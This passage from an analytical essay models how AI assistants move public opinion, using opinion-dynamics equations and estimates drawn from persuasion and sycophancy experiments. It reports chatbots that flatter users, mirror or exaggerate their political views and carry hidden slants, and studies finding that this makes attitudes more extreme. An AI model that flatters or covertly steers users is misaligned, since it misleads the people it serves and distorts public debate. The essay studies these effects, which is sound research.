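None of these experiments measured the assistant's position on the same scale as people's opinions. An assistant told to argue for one side may still make concessions, so readers may place its text at 0.80 instead of 1.00. The same shift of 0.10 would then be a quarter of the gap, and β would be 0.36. The forecast for public opinion changes less than β does, because the estimate of reliance is higher when the assistant's position is less extreme. With constant exposure, the average would settle at 0.58 instead of 0.61.

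Stubbornness is a more serious problem, because an experiment measures (1 - λ)β and can't separate λ from β. In the US presidential experiment, the chatbot closed about 4 per cent of the gap. If λ is 0.3, β is 0.06 and the pull is 0.12. But Americans may have relied on the chatbot as much as Canadians did, with β at 0.24, and been more stubborn about Trump and Harris. Then λ is about 0.82 and the pull is 0.05. The result is consistent with both pulls, although one is two and a half times the other.

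The measured effect also depends on the comparison group. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a persuasive conversation with no conversation, which gives the effect of adding an assistant. Shu and colleagues compared two texts that people read for the same purpose, which gives the effect of replacing one source with another. If readers give GPT-4o and Wikipedia equal weight, this effect is (1 - λ)β times the difference between the two sources' positions. As earlier calculations showed, it can be much smaller than the effect of adding a source.

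The 0.10 that Shu and colleagues found on the five-point scale equals 0.025 on the 0 to 1 scale. If everyone switched from Wikipedia to the AI summaries, and every round of discussion included one, the average opinion in a population with λ = 0.3 would move by 0.025/(0.3 + (1 - λ)β). This is about 0.05 if (1 - λ)β is 0.167, as in the worked example, and can't exceed 0.083. The calculation doesn't require either source's position, so it avoids the problem of measuring a.

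### Why one conversation doesn't measure reliance

The last column of the table assumes constant exposure, but people in the experiments usually had one short conversation on an issue, which lasted nine minutes on average in the British experiments. The pull would reach 0.36 only if every person gave the assistant the same share of attention each time they reconsidered the issue. If they talked to it in only one round out of five, their average reliance would fall from 0.24 to about 0.05, the value in the reference population.

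We don't know how often that is, because a round has no fixed length. A person who rethinks immigration twice a year and asks an assistant both times could have a high reliance on that issue despite rarely using the assistant, while someone who asks for recipes every day could have a reliance of zero on immigration.

The share of people who ask makes a similar difference. Suppose 13 per cent of the population had the conversation from the worked example in every round, the rest never did, and everyone listened equally to everyone else. The pull would be 0.067 and the average opinion would rise to 0.44. If only 1 per cent had the conversation, the average would rise to 0.403. The 13 per cent figure is the share of British voters who looked for information in a single week, when an election had made politics unusually prominent, and most of them were not talking to an assistant that argued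 for one side.

The experiments also leave out the other side's response, since nobody interrupted the chatbot or sent a rebuttal the next day. A campaign that sees its opponent's chatbot working can build its own, and the two chatbots' effects may cancel out. Vargiu and Nai point out that real political settings contain many competing messages and that people can avoid sources they dislike.

Television offers a rough comparison from outside the laboratory. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News, which began broadcasting in 1996, led 3 to 8 per cent of its viewers to vote Republican. If we loosely treat that as the share of a gap closed, the pull is 0.03 to 0.08 after repeated exposure to a source with a fairly constant position. Votes differ from survey answers, and a channel, unlike an assistant, can't answer its viewers' objections. Still, the comparison gives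 reason to doubt that a pull of 0.36 would hold up in ordinary political life.

These experiments could also understate how far an assistant moves opinion. Most used models from 2025 or earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points of persuasion, although this relationship was clear only among models with the same post-training. People in the US election experiment also knew what the chatbot was trying to do, while users of an ordinary assistant with a hidden slant would not.

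### What is left after a month

Two of the research teams contacted participants again about a month later. In the British experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. In the US election experiment, about a third remained, according to Vargiu and Nai. Neither Fisher and colleagues nor Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether the effects lasted.

If innate opinions are fixed, any effect fades once exposure stops. How fast it fades depends on W_ii, the weight a person gives their own last opinion when averaging it with the opinions of others. If only one person talked to the assistant, the remaining shift in their opinion is multiplied by about (1 - λ)W_ii in each later round, which is 0.35 when λ = 0.3 and W_ii = 0.5.

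If a round lasts a month, the model predicts that 35 per cent of the shift in opinion will remain after a month, which is close to what both teams found. If a round lasts a week, only about 1.5 per cent should remain after four weeks. Giving more weight to one's own last opinion slows the decline, but even someone who listened to nobody else would keep only 24 per cent of the shift after four rounds. Unless people reconsider these issues very rarely, the experiments suggest that the innate opinion itself moved.

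That would make the influence more serious than the formula for q implies. In the model, a person's innate opinion has a weight of 0.46 in their settled opinion if nobody around them changes, with the same λ and W_ii. If a conversation shifts their opinion by 0.10 at first and 0.04 remains, their innate opinion must therefore have moved by about 0.087. If one conversation did this to everybody, and influence given and received balanced, the average opinion would settle 0.087 higher even if nobody used the assistant again, because people would no longer be pulling one another back towards the old average.

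A more cautious interpretation is that a survey, which people fill in alone, records something closer to their innate opinion than to what they would say among friends. The innate opinion would then have moved by only 0.04, and so would the average. The experiments don't show which interpretation is right, because they didn't measure what participants said to anyone else.

A single follow-up also can't distinguish a permanent change from slow fading. If the remaining 0.04 reflects a new innate opinion, it should still be there after three months, but if the effect shrinks to 40 per cent of its size every month, only about 0.006 will be left.

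The difference grows with repeated use. Suppose a person starts at 0.40, has one conversation a month with an assistant at 1.00, and is not influenced by other people. If each conversation permanently closes a fifteenth of the gap (0.04 out of 0.60), the person reaches 0.74 after a year and continues moving towards 1.00. If every effect fades to 40 per cent within a month, the person's opinion soon alternates between about 0.55 just after a conversation and 0.46 just before the next. Both calculations assume that the twelfth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which these experiments did not test.

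### Small shifts and large audiences

Small effects may matter because so many people use the same assistants. Mor Naaman, a researcher on the autocomplete study, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That is about 0.3 per cent of the votes cast there in 2024. Vargiu and Nai compare the chatbots with political advertising, which they say realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares recent models directly with standard campaign advertisements and concludes that AI can be a powerful alternative.

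How many votes a shift in ratings changes depends on how many people are near the midpoint. If opinions were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and everybody moved by 0.025, 2.5 per cent of people would cross the midpoint. Far fewer would cross it if most people were close to 0 or 1. The stronger effect on people who oppose the chatbot's candidate may therefore change how much they dislike that candidate more often than it changes their vote.

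Alternatively, laboratory effects may overstate real ones because participants had to pay attention. Fisher and colleagues required at least three interactions with the model. The experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), which tested warnings before a persuasive conversation, required at least three exchanges. Hackenburg and colleagues required only two turns, but their participants averaged seven, so they were evidently willing to continue. However, they had signed up for a paid study and had no competing reason to leave. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how many people would sustain a demanding political discussion with AI outside a survey.

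This objection is strong against chatbots built to persuade. A campaign can pay to show people an advertisement they don't want, but it can't make them argue with a chatbot for nine minutes. The people most willing to talk may also be those who already agree, and their opinions have the least room to move.

Lack of interest in political argument is less of an obstacle when the slant is in an assistant that people already use, because someone who asks what a law does will probably read the answer. The default summaries moved opinion by only about a quarter as much as the persuasive conversations did, but people didn't have to want a political argument to read them. Their effect on public opinion depends on whether the slant is consistent across topics, how often people ask, and which source they would otherwise have read.

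A more informative experiment would randomly assign regular users to versions of an assistant with different slants for several months, and survey them during and after that period. The surveys during use would show whether the effects of repeated answers add up, and the later ones would show whether innate opinions had moved. The experiment would also need to track the people around the users to measure how much of the shift the users pass on.

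## Assistants that adapt to each user

In the fixed-voice model, the assistant expresses the same position, a, to every user, but real assistants often change their answers to suit the person asking. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of one user who asks whether films are getting longer and another who asks whether they are getting shorter. A chatbot will probably agree with both. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with or flatter users more than is warranted. An assistant can also adapt without sycophancy, for instance by drawing on earlier conversations to explain an issue from the user's political viewpoint.

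### Repeating part of the user's view

Suppose a share σ of each answer repeats the user's current opinion, and the rest supports the assistant's usual position:

a_i = (1 - σ)a + σ x_i

The share σ measures mirroring. If a is 0.6 and σ is 0.5, a user at 0.2 hears 0.4 and a user at 0.8 hears 0.7. Putting this answer into the equilibrium equation gives

x_i = λ s_i + (1 - λ)[(1 - β) Σ_j W_ij x_j + β(1 - σ)a + βσ x_i]

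Setting every innate opinion to 0 and a to 1, as before, gives an equation for the assistant's pull:

q = (1 - λ)(1 - β + βσ)q + (1 - λ)β(1 - σ)

The terms in q on the right have a total weight of (1 - λ)(1 - β(1 - σ)). Moving them to the left gives

q = (1 - λ)β(1 - σ) / (λ + (1 - λ)β(1 - σ))

This is the earlier formula with β(1 - σ) in place of β. An assistant that half mirrors each user (σ = 0.5) therefore has the same pull as a fixed assistant that users rely on half as much. In the reference population, this reduces the pull from 0.104 to 0.055 and the shift in the average opinion from 0.021 to 0.011.

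The persuasion experiments already include some of this effect. If a chatbot mirrored the opinions of the people it was trying to persuade, the reliance calculated from their change of opinion was already β(1 - σ), and reducing it again would count the mirroring twice. A further reduction makes sense only if ordinary assistants mirror users more than chatbots instructed to argue for one side do.

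### An assistant that only mirrors

With σ = 1, the assistant's own position disappears from the equation. Collecting the terms in x_i gives

[1 - (1 - λ)β] x_i = λ s_i + (1 - λ)(1 - β) Σ_j W_ij x_j

Dividing by the square bracket turns this into an ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen model without an assistant, in which everyone's stubbornness is

λ' = λ / (1 - (1 - λ)β)

With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, λ' is 0.3/0.86, or about 0.35. λ' is higher than λ because people spend a fifth of their outside attention hearing their own view repeated, which leaves less for other people, even though they are no more attached to their innate opinions than before.

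If each person gives as much influence as they receive, the average opinion stays at the average innate opinion. Otherwise, even an assistant with no position of its own can move the average. In the earlier example where the public listens only to a few commentators, a fully mirroring assistant with a reliance of 0.2 lowers the public's average opinion from about 0.75 to about 0.73, because it takes attention away from the commentators.

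Mirroring has a different effect on disagreement. The table shows the reference population's average opinion and the gap between the two camps from the earlier example. Without an assistant, the average is 0.400 and the gap is 0.409.

| Mirroring σ | Average at β = 0.05 | Gap at β = 0.05 | Average at β = 0.20 | Gap at β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.421 | 0.385 | 0.464 | 0.326 |
| 0.5 | 0.411 | 0.400 | 0.438 | 0.373 |
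| 0.8 | 0.405 | 0.409 | 0.417 | 0.409 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.400 | 0.437 |

When σ is 0.8, the gap is the same as without an assistant, however much people rely on it. People in this population get 90 per cent of what they hear from their own camp and 10 per cent from the other, so what the two camps hear from other people differs by 80 per cent of the gap between them. An assistant that mirrors less than this exposes people to more disagreement than the conversations it replaces. In a population where the camps mix freely, the threshold is zero, so any mirroring makes the gap wider than it would be without the assistant. The same assistant could therefore reduce disagreement in a divided society but preserve it in a well-mixed one.

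An assistant with a long memory might repeat what a user has believed for years instead of what the user thinks today. If it fully mirrors innate opinions, the equivalent stubbornness is λ + (1 - λ)β. This is 0.44 in the example where mirroring current opinions gave 0.35. Users would then hear an argument for their old view whenever a friend had begun to change their minds.

### Exaggerating the user's side

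A sycophantic assistant may go further than the user does. Someone who mildly favours a policy might receive a list of strong arguments for it and none against. We can represent this by letting the assistant reply

a_i = 0.5 + (1 + δ)(x_i - 0.5)

where δ is the degree of exaggeration. At δ = 0 this is full mirroring. At δ = 0.5, a user at 0.6 hears 0.65 and a user at 0.2 hears 0.05.

To see whether opinions settle, measure them by their distance from the midpoint, y_i = x_i - 0.5. The update rule becomes

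y_i(t+1) = λ(s_i - 0.5) + (1 - λ)[(1 - β) Σ_j W_ij y_j(t) + β(1 + δ) y_i(t)]

The weights inside the square bracket add up to 1 + βδ, which is more than 1. If everyone is the same distance from the midpoint, what they hear multiplies that distance by (1 - λ)(1 + βδ) each round, and their innate opinions then add a constant amount. The process settles only if this factor is below 1, which means

βδ < λ/(1 - λ)

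With a stubbornness of 0.3, the limit is about 0.43. To cross it, δ would have to exceed 8.6 at a reliance of 0.05, but only 2.1 at a reliance of 0.2.

Below the limit, the assistant has the same kind of effect as an editor that exaggerates. It shifts the average toward the majority, even though it favors neither camp. With β = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, the average in the reference population falls from 0.400 to 0.394 and the gap between the camps grows from 0.409 to 0.433.

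Above the limit, the linear equations make opinions grow without bound, but opinions and the assistant's answers must both stay between 0 and 1. The assistant therefore acts like two sources with fixed opinions, one at 0 for people on one side and one at 1 for people on the other. Opinions settle again, but short of the extremes, because people's innate opinions still count.

However, where people's opinions settle can now depend on where they start. Suppose everyone has an innate opinion of 0.48, a stubbornness of 0.3 and a reliance of 0.2, and δ is 3. If people begin by voicing their innate opinions, they settle at about 0.33. If a speech or a scandal first raises everyone's expressed opinion to 0.6, they settle at about 0.65 and stay there, although nobody's innate opinion has changed. In the ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen model, a temporary event has no lasting effect. With these values, two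 outcomes are possible only if the shared innate opinion is between about 0.45 and 0.55, so the danger is greatest on questions where people have no strong view.

An exaggeration of δ = 3 means that a user at 0.6 hears 0.9. This seems possible for a chatbot that declares complete agreement and gives only supporting arguments. The reliance of 0.2 is harder to justify for a whole population. With a reliance of 0.05, a user at 0.55 would have to hear almost 1.

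### How far the answers move

*Beyond One-Way Influence*, by Jiang, Guo and colleagues, reports the most direct measurement of σ. They instructed GPT-4o to take the opposite side from each person on one of 50 controversial questions, then had the two debate for at least ten minutes. On a five-point scale, the person and the model began 3.46 points apart on average. By the end, the model's position had changed by 1.19 points. If all of that change was towards the user, σ was 1.19/3.46, or about 0.34.

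Another group debated a version that had information about them, including their demographic details, views on related subjects and opening argument. This version changed by 1.48 points out of 3.54, which gives a σ of about 0.42. In the reference population, these two values would reduce the assistant's shift from 0.021 to 0.014 and 0.013.

Both values are rough. Jiang and colleagues measured the model's position after the debate, so users heard a less accommodating position for much of the conversation. They also averaged the size of the changes, ignoring their direction, and in 25 of the 166 conversations the gap didn't narrow. But the instruction to oppose the user, which an ordinary assistant doesn't have, may have made the model less accommodating.

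The human participants' opinions changed by 0.87 points with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalised one, compared with 0.75 in a control group. Neither difference from the control group was statistically significant, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that human opinions barely shifted. But the control group had read a statement against their own view and could search the web, so the comparison measures only what conversation adds to reading. The standard chatbot's advantage over the control group was 0.12 points on a five-point scale, or 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale. Hackenburg and colleagues found about the same advantage for conversation over a written message, and groups of just over 80 people were too small to detect it reliably. The debates are therefore better evidence about σ than about β.

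In everyday use, an assistant can mirror a person only as far as it has information about them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, who made an average of 90 queries each. They then had models explain political topics with and without access to these conversations, and the students rated how well each explanation reflected their views. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred the political views of 71 per cent of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45 per cent. Where the models inferred correctly, the ratings were about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale.

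A four-point scale has a range of 3, so this corresponds very loosely to a σ about 0.1 to 0.2 higher for students whose views were available to the model, with no clear increase for the others. The students rated resemblance, not the position an answer supported, so the conversion could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

This unevenness would matter if assistants had the most information about their heaviest users. Suppose half of the reference population has a reliance of 0.09 and a σ of 0.8, the other half has a reliance of 0.01 and no mirroring, and everyone listens equally to everyone else. The average reliance is still 0.05, and the average σ is 0.4. The pull is 0.032, about half the 0.065 that these averages would suggest, because the assistant mirrors the people who listen to it most.

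Mirroring also varies between models and types of information. Jain and colleagues gave five models a short memory profile of each user and asked for personal advice. Overly agreeable answers became 45 per cent more common with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 per cent more common with Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT repeated with Grok, documents political mirroring, in which a chatbot adopts the framing of the persona it is talking to.

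### What users make of the answers

Another way to estimate σ is to see whether conversations bring people on opposite sides closer together. Suppose two people each have one conversation, and each person's new opinion gives weight k to the assistant's answer and 1 - k to their old opinion. The conversations multiply the gap between their opinions by 1 - k(1 - σ). Compared with people who had no conversation, they end up closer together if σ is below 1, equally far apart if σ is 1, and further apart if σ is above 1, which means the assistant exaggerates.

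By this test, ordinary chatbots only partly mirror their users. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,510 Americans each made decisions in ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing savings or rating a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. They first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for a few minutes or went straight to the decision. Of the considerations the chatbot raised, 62 per cent supported the user's leaning. Even so, the conversations narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations.

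We can also estimate σ from the 62 per cent figure by treating the share of arguments in favour as the answer's position. People who lean in favour get answers at 0.62, and people who lean against get answers at 0.38. If their opinions are 0.7 and 0.3, σ is 0.24/0.40, or 0.6. If their opinions are 0.9 and 0.1, σ is 0.24/0.80, or 0.3.

A second version of the chatbot had an extra instruction to help people feel confident about the way they were leaning. It narrowed the gap less than the ordinary chatbot did, and its effect was not significantly different from that of no conversation, which suggests a σ near 1. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent of them predicted that even the ordinary chatbot would drive people apart.

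Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the narrowing to information. The ordinary chatbot made answers more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, and people converged more when it stated more facts or raised more opposing arguments. They suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. Someone who knows that an assistant always sounds agreeable will pay more attention when it raises an objection. The σ that matters for public opinion may therefore be lower than the σ in the text. In line with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users.

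The tasks were mostly economic decisions, where people may welcome advice. The evidence on politics is less reassuring. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics, including gun control and abortion. Conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

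In the model, the first result requires the assistant to exaggerate the user's opinion, because hearing one's own opinion repeated can't make it more extreme. Consistent with this, Rathje and colleagues found that a one-sided presentation of facts increased extremity, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the same experiments found no effect from standard models without special instructions. That could mean that σ is near 1, or that people gave the chatbot almost no weight on subjects they had already thought about.

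Agreement alone may also make people more extreme, an effect that averaging can't represent. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a model of an ideal reasoner who treats a chatbot's approval as evidence. The reasoner proposes an idea, becomes more confident when the chatbot affirms it, and returns with a bolder version, which the chatbot also affirms. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a person at 0.7 who hears 0.7 stays at 0.7. Someone who takes agreement as independent confirmation would move to perhaps 0.75, so a chatbot that exactly mirrors a user's opinion could have the same effect as one that exaggerates it.

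Experiments on personal conflicts support the same conclusion. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single sycophantic conversation made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the experiments compared sycophantic AI with an AI designed not to be sycophantic, so they don't show whether people would have been better off with no AI. The results support a σ of 1 or some exaggeration on questions about one's own behaviour, but they don't measure opinions on public issues.

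A chatbot can also take the opposite side to the user. If it replies 1 - x_i, its usual position is 0.5 and σ is -1, so it pulls the user towards the midpoint as strongly as a fixed voice at 0.5 with twice the reliance. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a chatbot on the question of whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. Among 83 people, 59 per cent changed their stance after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31 per cent for a balanced one and 33 per cent for one that always agreed.

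An assistant that only agrees shouldn't make anyone change sides, so the last figure suggests that about a third of participants changed their stated position for other reasons, such as thinking about the question for longer. The other figures probably include such changes too. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. Participants also trusted the opposing chatbot less than the agreeing one (4.6 out of 7, compared with 5.2). Over time, distrust could make people rely on it less and cancel some of the gain.

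*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, found signs in the conversations that people with more extreme views became entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them. Entrenchment conflicts with the model's averaging rule, which predicts that people move further when the disagreement is larger.

### The Financial Times analysis

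John Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, 28 March 2026) applied this kind of reasoning to a whole electorate. It used tens of thousands of survey responses to test how chatbots affect conversations about politics. The responses came from the Cooperative Election Study, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). Every chatbot nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok drew them towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek drew them towards the centre-left. Hardline partisans on both sides moved away from the extremes on average even when the chatbots knew their political leanings.

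Language models simulated the users, as James Rosen-Birch explains in his criticism of the analysis in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion by giving 80 per cent of the weight to the initial position and 20 per cent to the chatbot's answer, so the weight k was 0.2 by assumption. The analysis therefore measured how chatbots' answers compare with users' positions, and it could not have found that people ignore those answers.

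The result about partisans implies that σ was below 1 but gives little indication of how far below. With k = 0.2, two opponents end up 10 per cent closer together if σ is 0.5 and 2 per cent closer if σ is 0.9. Both would count as moderation, even though an assistant with σ = 0.9 mirrors nine tenths of what users tell it and has only a tenth of the effective reliance of a fixed voice.

Rosen-Birch objects that the 20 per cent figure comes from a study in which researchers told the models to persuade. The figure is close to the 16 per cent estimate from the British experiments, so it is roughly right for a persuasive chatbot but probably too high for an ordinary answer. The objection affects the size of the nudge but not its direction.

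He also argues that the article ignores sycophancy. This criticism is less fair, since Burn-Murdoch did test chatbots that knew users' leanings. But an assistant learns more from weeks of conversation than that someone is conservative, and Jiang and colleagues' debates suggest that models give way further as users argue back. It is also unclear whether a language model playing a partisan would argue back as a real partisan does.

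The same problem affects the largest simulation of adaptive assistants. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, ran 50,000 group discussions on 50 controversial statements, with language models playing all the humans. In some discussions, each simulated person also consulted an assistant instructed to agree, disagree or stay neutral. After seven rounds, the researchers compared these groups' average rating with that of groups without an assistant.

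In mixed groups, a neutral assistant with no information about the user changed the average rating by 0.069 on a five-point scale, and a disagreeing one changed it by 0.123. When the disagreeing assistant had profile details such as the user's religion, the change was 0.211, or about 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale. Agreement had less effect than disagreement, as the mirroring model predicts. The neutral assistant had more effect in groups of similar people, at 0.123. This also fits the model, because in those groups the assistant replaced conversations that would have repeated the user's own view.

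These figures don't determine σ, because Grisold and Schneider measured the size of each change but not its direction. The same number could reflect a shift toward moderation or toward extremity. Random variation between runs also produces a positive difference, so part of the 0.069 may be noise. Grisold and Schneider present the results as hypotheses to test on people.

Their results suggest that personalisation may help an assistant choose convincing arguments, which raises β, or lead it to give way to the user, which raises σ. In the debates of Jiang and colleagues, personalisation increased σ from 0.34 to 0.42. Reliance would have to rise by about 13 per cent to keep the pull the same.

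### Why the estimates differ

The estimates run from about 0.3 for a chatbot instructed to oppose the user to 1 or more for one instructed to agree. Much of this range reflects those instructions. For ordinary assistants, the best evidence, from Conlon and Schwardmann, suggests a value between about 0.3 and 0.6 if the share of supporting arguments is a fair measure of position.

Researchers also use the word "sycophancy" for different behaviours. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several, including agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in a personal conflict and supporting their political views. Only the last is close to σ. An assistant that warmly praises a question and then contradicts the user would score high for flattery but low for mirroring.

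The conclusion also depends on what the assistant is compared with. Conlon and Schwardmann compared having a conversation with having none, so any σ below 1 brought people together. If the assistant replaces conversations with other people, the threshold is lower and depends on how much those people disagree with the user. An assistant with a σ of 0.6 would narrow the gap in the two-camp example but widen it in a population where the camps give each other a quarter of their attention, because the threshold there is 0.5.

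Companies can also change σ. Brady and Finkel's *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* argues that the moderating results come from chatbots that researchers designed to challenge users, and that advertising will reward the opposite. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT early in 2026, which gives it a reason to keep people talking. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones.

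So far, the market hasn't clearly moved that way. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no increase in sycophancy over time. Their participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Users may like some validation without wanting more than they already get, which would reconcile this result with the preference Rathje and colleagues found.

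Reducing sycophancy has a drawback that neither side of this argument mentions. The less an assistant defers to its users, the more it matters which position it supports. If a company lowers σ from 0.5 to 0 and leaves the assistant's usual position at 0.6, the shift in the reference population's average opinion nearly doubles, from 0.011 to 0.021.

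## Assistants that learn from the opinions they influence

In the models so far, an assistant's usual position comes from outside the population, even if the assistant adapts its answers within a conversation. But developers train language models on what people write, and some of those people have talked to earlier models. The position a then depends on people's opinions, which in turn depend on a.

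Three teams have modelled this loop, and all three find that people's opinions converge. They assume different rules for how people change their minds, and they disagree about what is wrong with convergence.

### A platform that predicts its users

In *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, Wu and colleagues study a platform that predicts each user's opinion and shows them content to match, as a recommender system does. Their algorithm puts one loop inside another. Each period begins with the platform's prediction f_i drawing person i away from their innate opinion:

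starting opinion of person i = (1 - p) s_i + p f_i

p is the person's susceptibility to the platform. (Wu and colleagues call it β, but it isn't the reliance defined earlier, and their α is 1 - λ.) People then talk to one another under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, except that each person keeps returning to this starting opinion instead of s_i. At the end of the period, the platform records what everyone says, retrains, and makes new predictions.

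In the simplest case, the platform's predictions match the latest data perfectly, so f_i is what person i said at the end of the last period. The two people with innate opinions of 0.2 and 0.8, each with a stubbornness of 0.5, settled at 0.4 and 0.6 without a platform. If p is 0.5, they start the second period at 0.3 and 0.7, halfway between their innate opinions and what they last said, and discussion moves them to 0.433 and 0.567. The table shows how the gap between them changes, assuming that their opinions settle within each period.

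| Period | Gap at p = 0.5 | Gap at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.133 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.122 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.120 | 0.033 |
| Equilibrium | 0.120 | 0.029 |

The average stays at 0.5 throughout, so a poll that reported only the average would miss the change completely.

To see what the loop does in general, put x_i in place of f_i, since at equilibrium the prediction equals the opinion:

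x_i = λ[(1 - p) s_i + p x_i] + (1 - λ) Σ_j W_ij x_j

Collecting the terms in x_i turns this into an ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen model without a platform, in which everyone's stubbornness is

λ(1 - p)/(1 - λp)

This is lower than λ whenever p is between 0 and 1 and λ is below 1. With λ = 0.5, it is 0.33 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. People behave as if they were less attached to their innate opinions, because each period starts partly from the compromise from the last one.

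Wu and colleagues prove that if everyone has the same number of contacts, the same stubbornness and the same p, raising p reduces the variance of equilibrium opinions without changing their average. As p approaches 1, the equivalent stubbornness approaches zero and the population approaches consensus. This last result holds on any connected network, even one where people would swap opinions forever under DeGroot's rule.

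The average stays the same only because influence is balanced. In the earlier example where the public listens to a few commentators at 0.9, the public's average opinion was about 0.75. A perfectly predicting platform with p = 0.5 raises it to about 0.81. The platform has no position of its own, but it reinforces the influence people already have on one another.

### Why the same echo can have opposite effects

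An assistant that fully mirrors its users also tells them what they already think, but it keeps people apart, as the last section showed. If the two people gave half their outside attention to such an assistant, the gap between them would widen from 0.2 to 0.3, whereas the predicting platform at p = 0.5 narrows it to 0.12.

The mirroring assistant's echo takes weight away from other people, so they have less influence, whereas the echo in Wu and colleagues' platform takes weight away from the innate opinion, so other people have relatively more. If an echo took the same proportion from both, it would cancel out of the equation and the gap would stay at 0.2. Whether perfectly personalised predictions homogenise opinion therefore depends on an assumption about human psychology that the paper doesn't test. The assumption seems plausible for someone whose video feed gradually becomes their idea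 of what they like, and less so for someone who asks a chatbot instead of a friend about a tax proposal.

How much the gap between camps narrows also depends on p. In the reference population, where two camps of equal size settle 0.409 apart, the gap falls to 0.106 at p = 0.9. But a persuasive conversation closes only about a sixth of the distance between a person's opinion and the assistant's. If we set p to one sixth, the gap falls only to 0.385.

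Wu and colleagues also simulated the loop on two real networks, one of 2,163 members of the social network Pokec, with opinions about smoking, and one of 1,789 Yelp users who had reviewed the same oyster restaurant. When p was 1 for everyone, opinions converged almost completely under four prediction methods, including standard machine-learning ones, so the result doesn't require perfect predictions. The innate opinions and the data behind the predictions came from real profiles and reviews, but the researchers chose the values of p, so the simulations don't show that any platform has this much influence.

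Convergence can also be slow. The proof guarantees only that each retraining multiplies the distance from equilibrium by roughly the largest p in the population. If the largest p is 0.9, it could take 44 retrainings to close 99 per cent of the distance.

### Influence between strangers

A platform rarely has data on everyone. In another version of the model, the platform observes only some people and predicts that everyone else holds the average opinion of those it has observed.

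Suppose the example also includes a third person, who ignores other people but has a platform susceptibility of 0.5. The platform has no data on this person, so it predicts the average of the other two. If the first person's innate opinion rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the pair's average rises by 0.15 and the third person's opinion by 0.075. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model without a platform, the third person's opinion would not have changed. Wu and colleagues prove that this spillover always occurs if the unobserved person has any susceptibility to the platform. If everyone's susceptibility to the platform approaches 1, the whole population reaches consensus, including people who ignore everyone else.

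*How predictions drive consensus* (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026), a summary by two members of the team, compares this to online shopping. If one person looks at five products and buys a laptop, the site then shows that laptop to a stranger who looks at the same five. Language models are closer to this than to perfect personalisation, because they answer a new user mainly from what other people have written.

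The loop also makes targeting one person more effective. Suppose the platform always shows one user content at a chosen position and predicts everyone else's opinions perfectly. The target influences their contacts, the platform learns the contacts' new opinions and repeats them back, and the contacts drift further. Wu and colleagues prove that, in a network where everyone is connected to everyone else, the effect on a bystander who ignores the platform grows with other people's susceptibility to the platform.

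In a large population of this kind, the loop multiplies the target's total effect by (1 - λp)/(1 - p). With λ = 0.3, this factor is 1.7 at p = 0.5 and 7.3 at p = 0.9, but only 1.14 at p = 1/6. A study that measured the effect before the platform retrained would miss this amplification. The target's effect is still very small in absolute terms, because it is at most a few times one person's share in a population of a million.

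### An assistant that pools what people know

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an assistant that learns from everybody makes people better informed. Its model differs from Friedkin and Johnsen's in three ways that matter for public opinion. First, people follow DeGroot's rule, so they are not stubborn. Second, the question has a true answer, and each person starts with one noisy but unbiased signal of it. Third, everyone reaches consensus with or without an assistant, so the assistant can change only which opinion they agree on.

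In the notation used here, people update by

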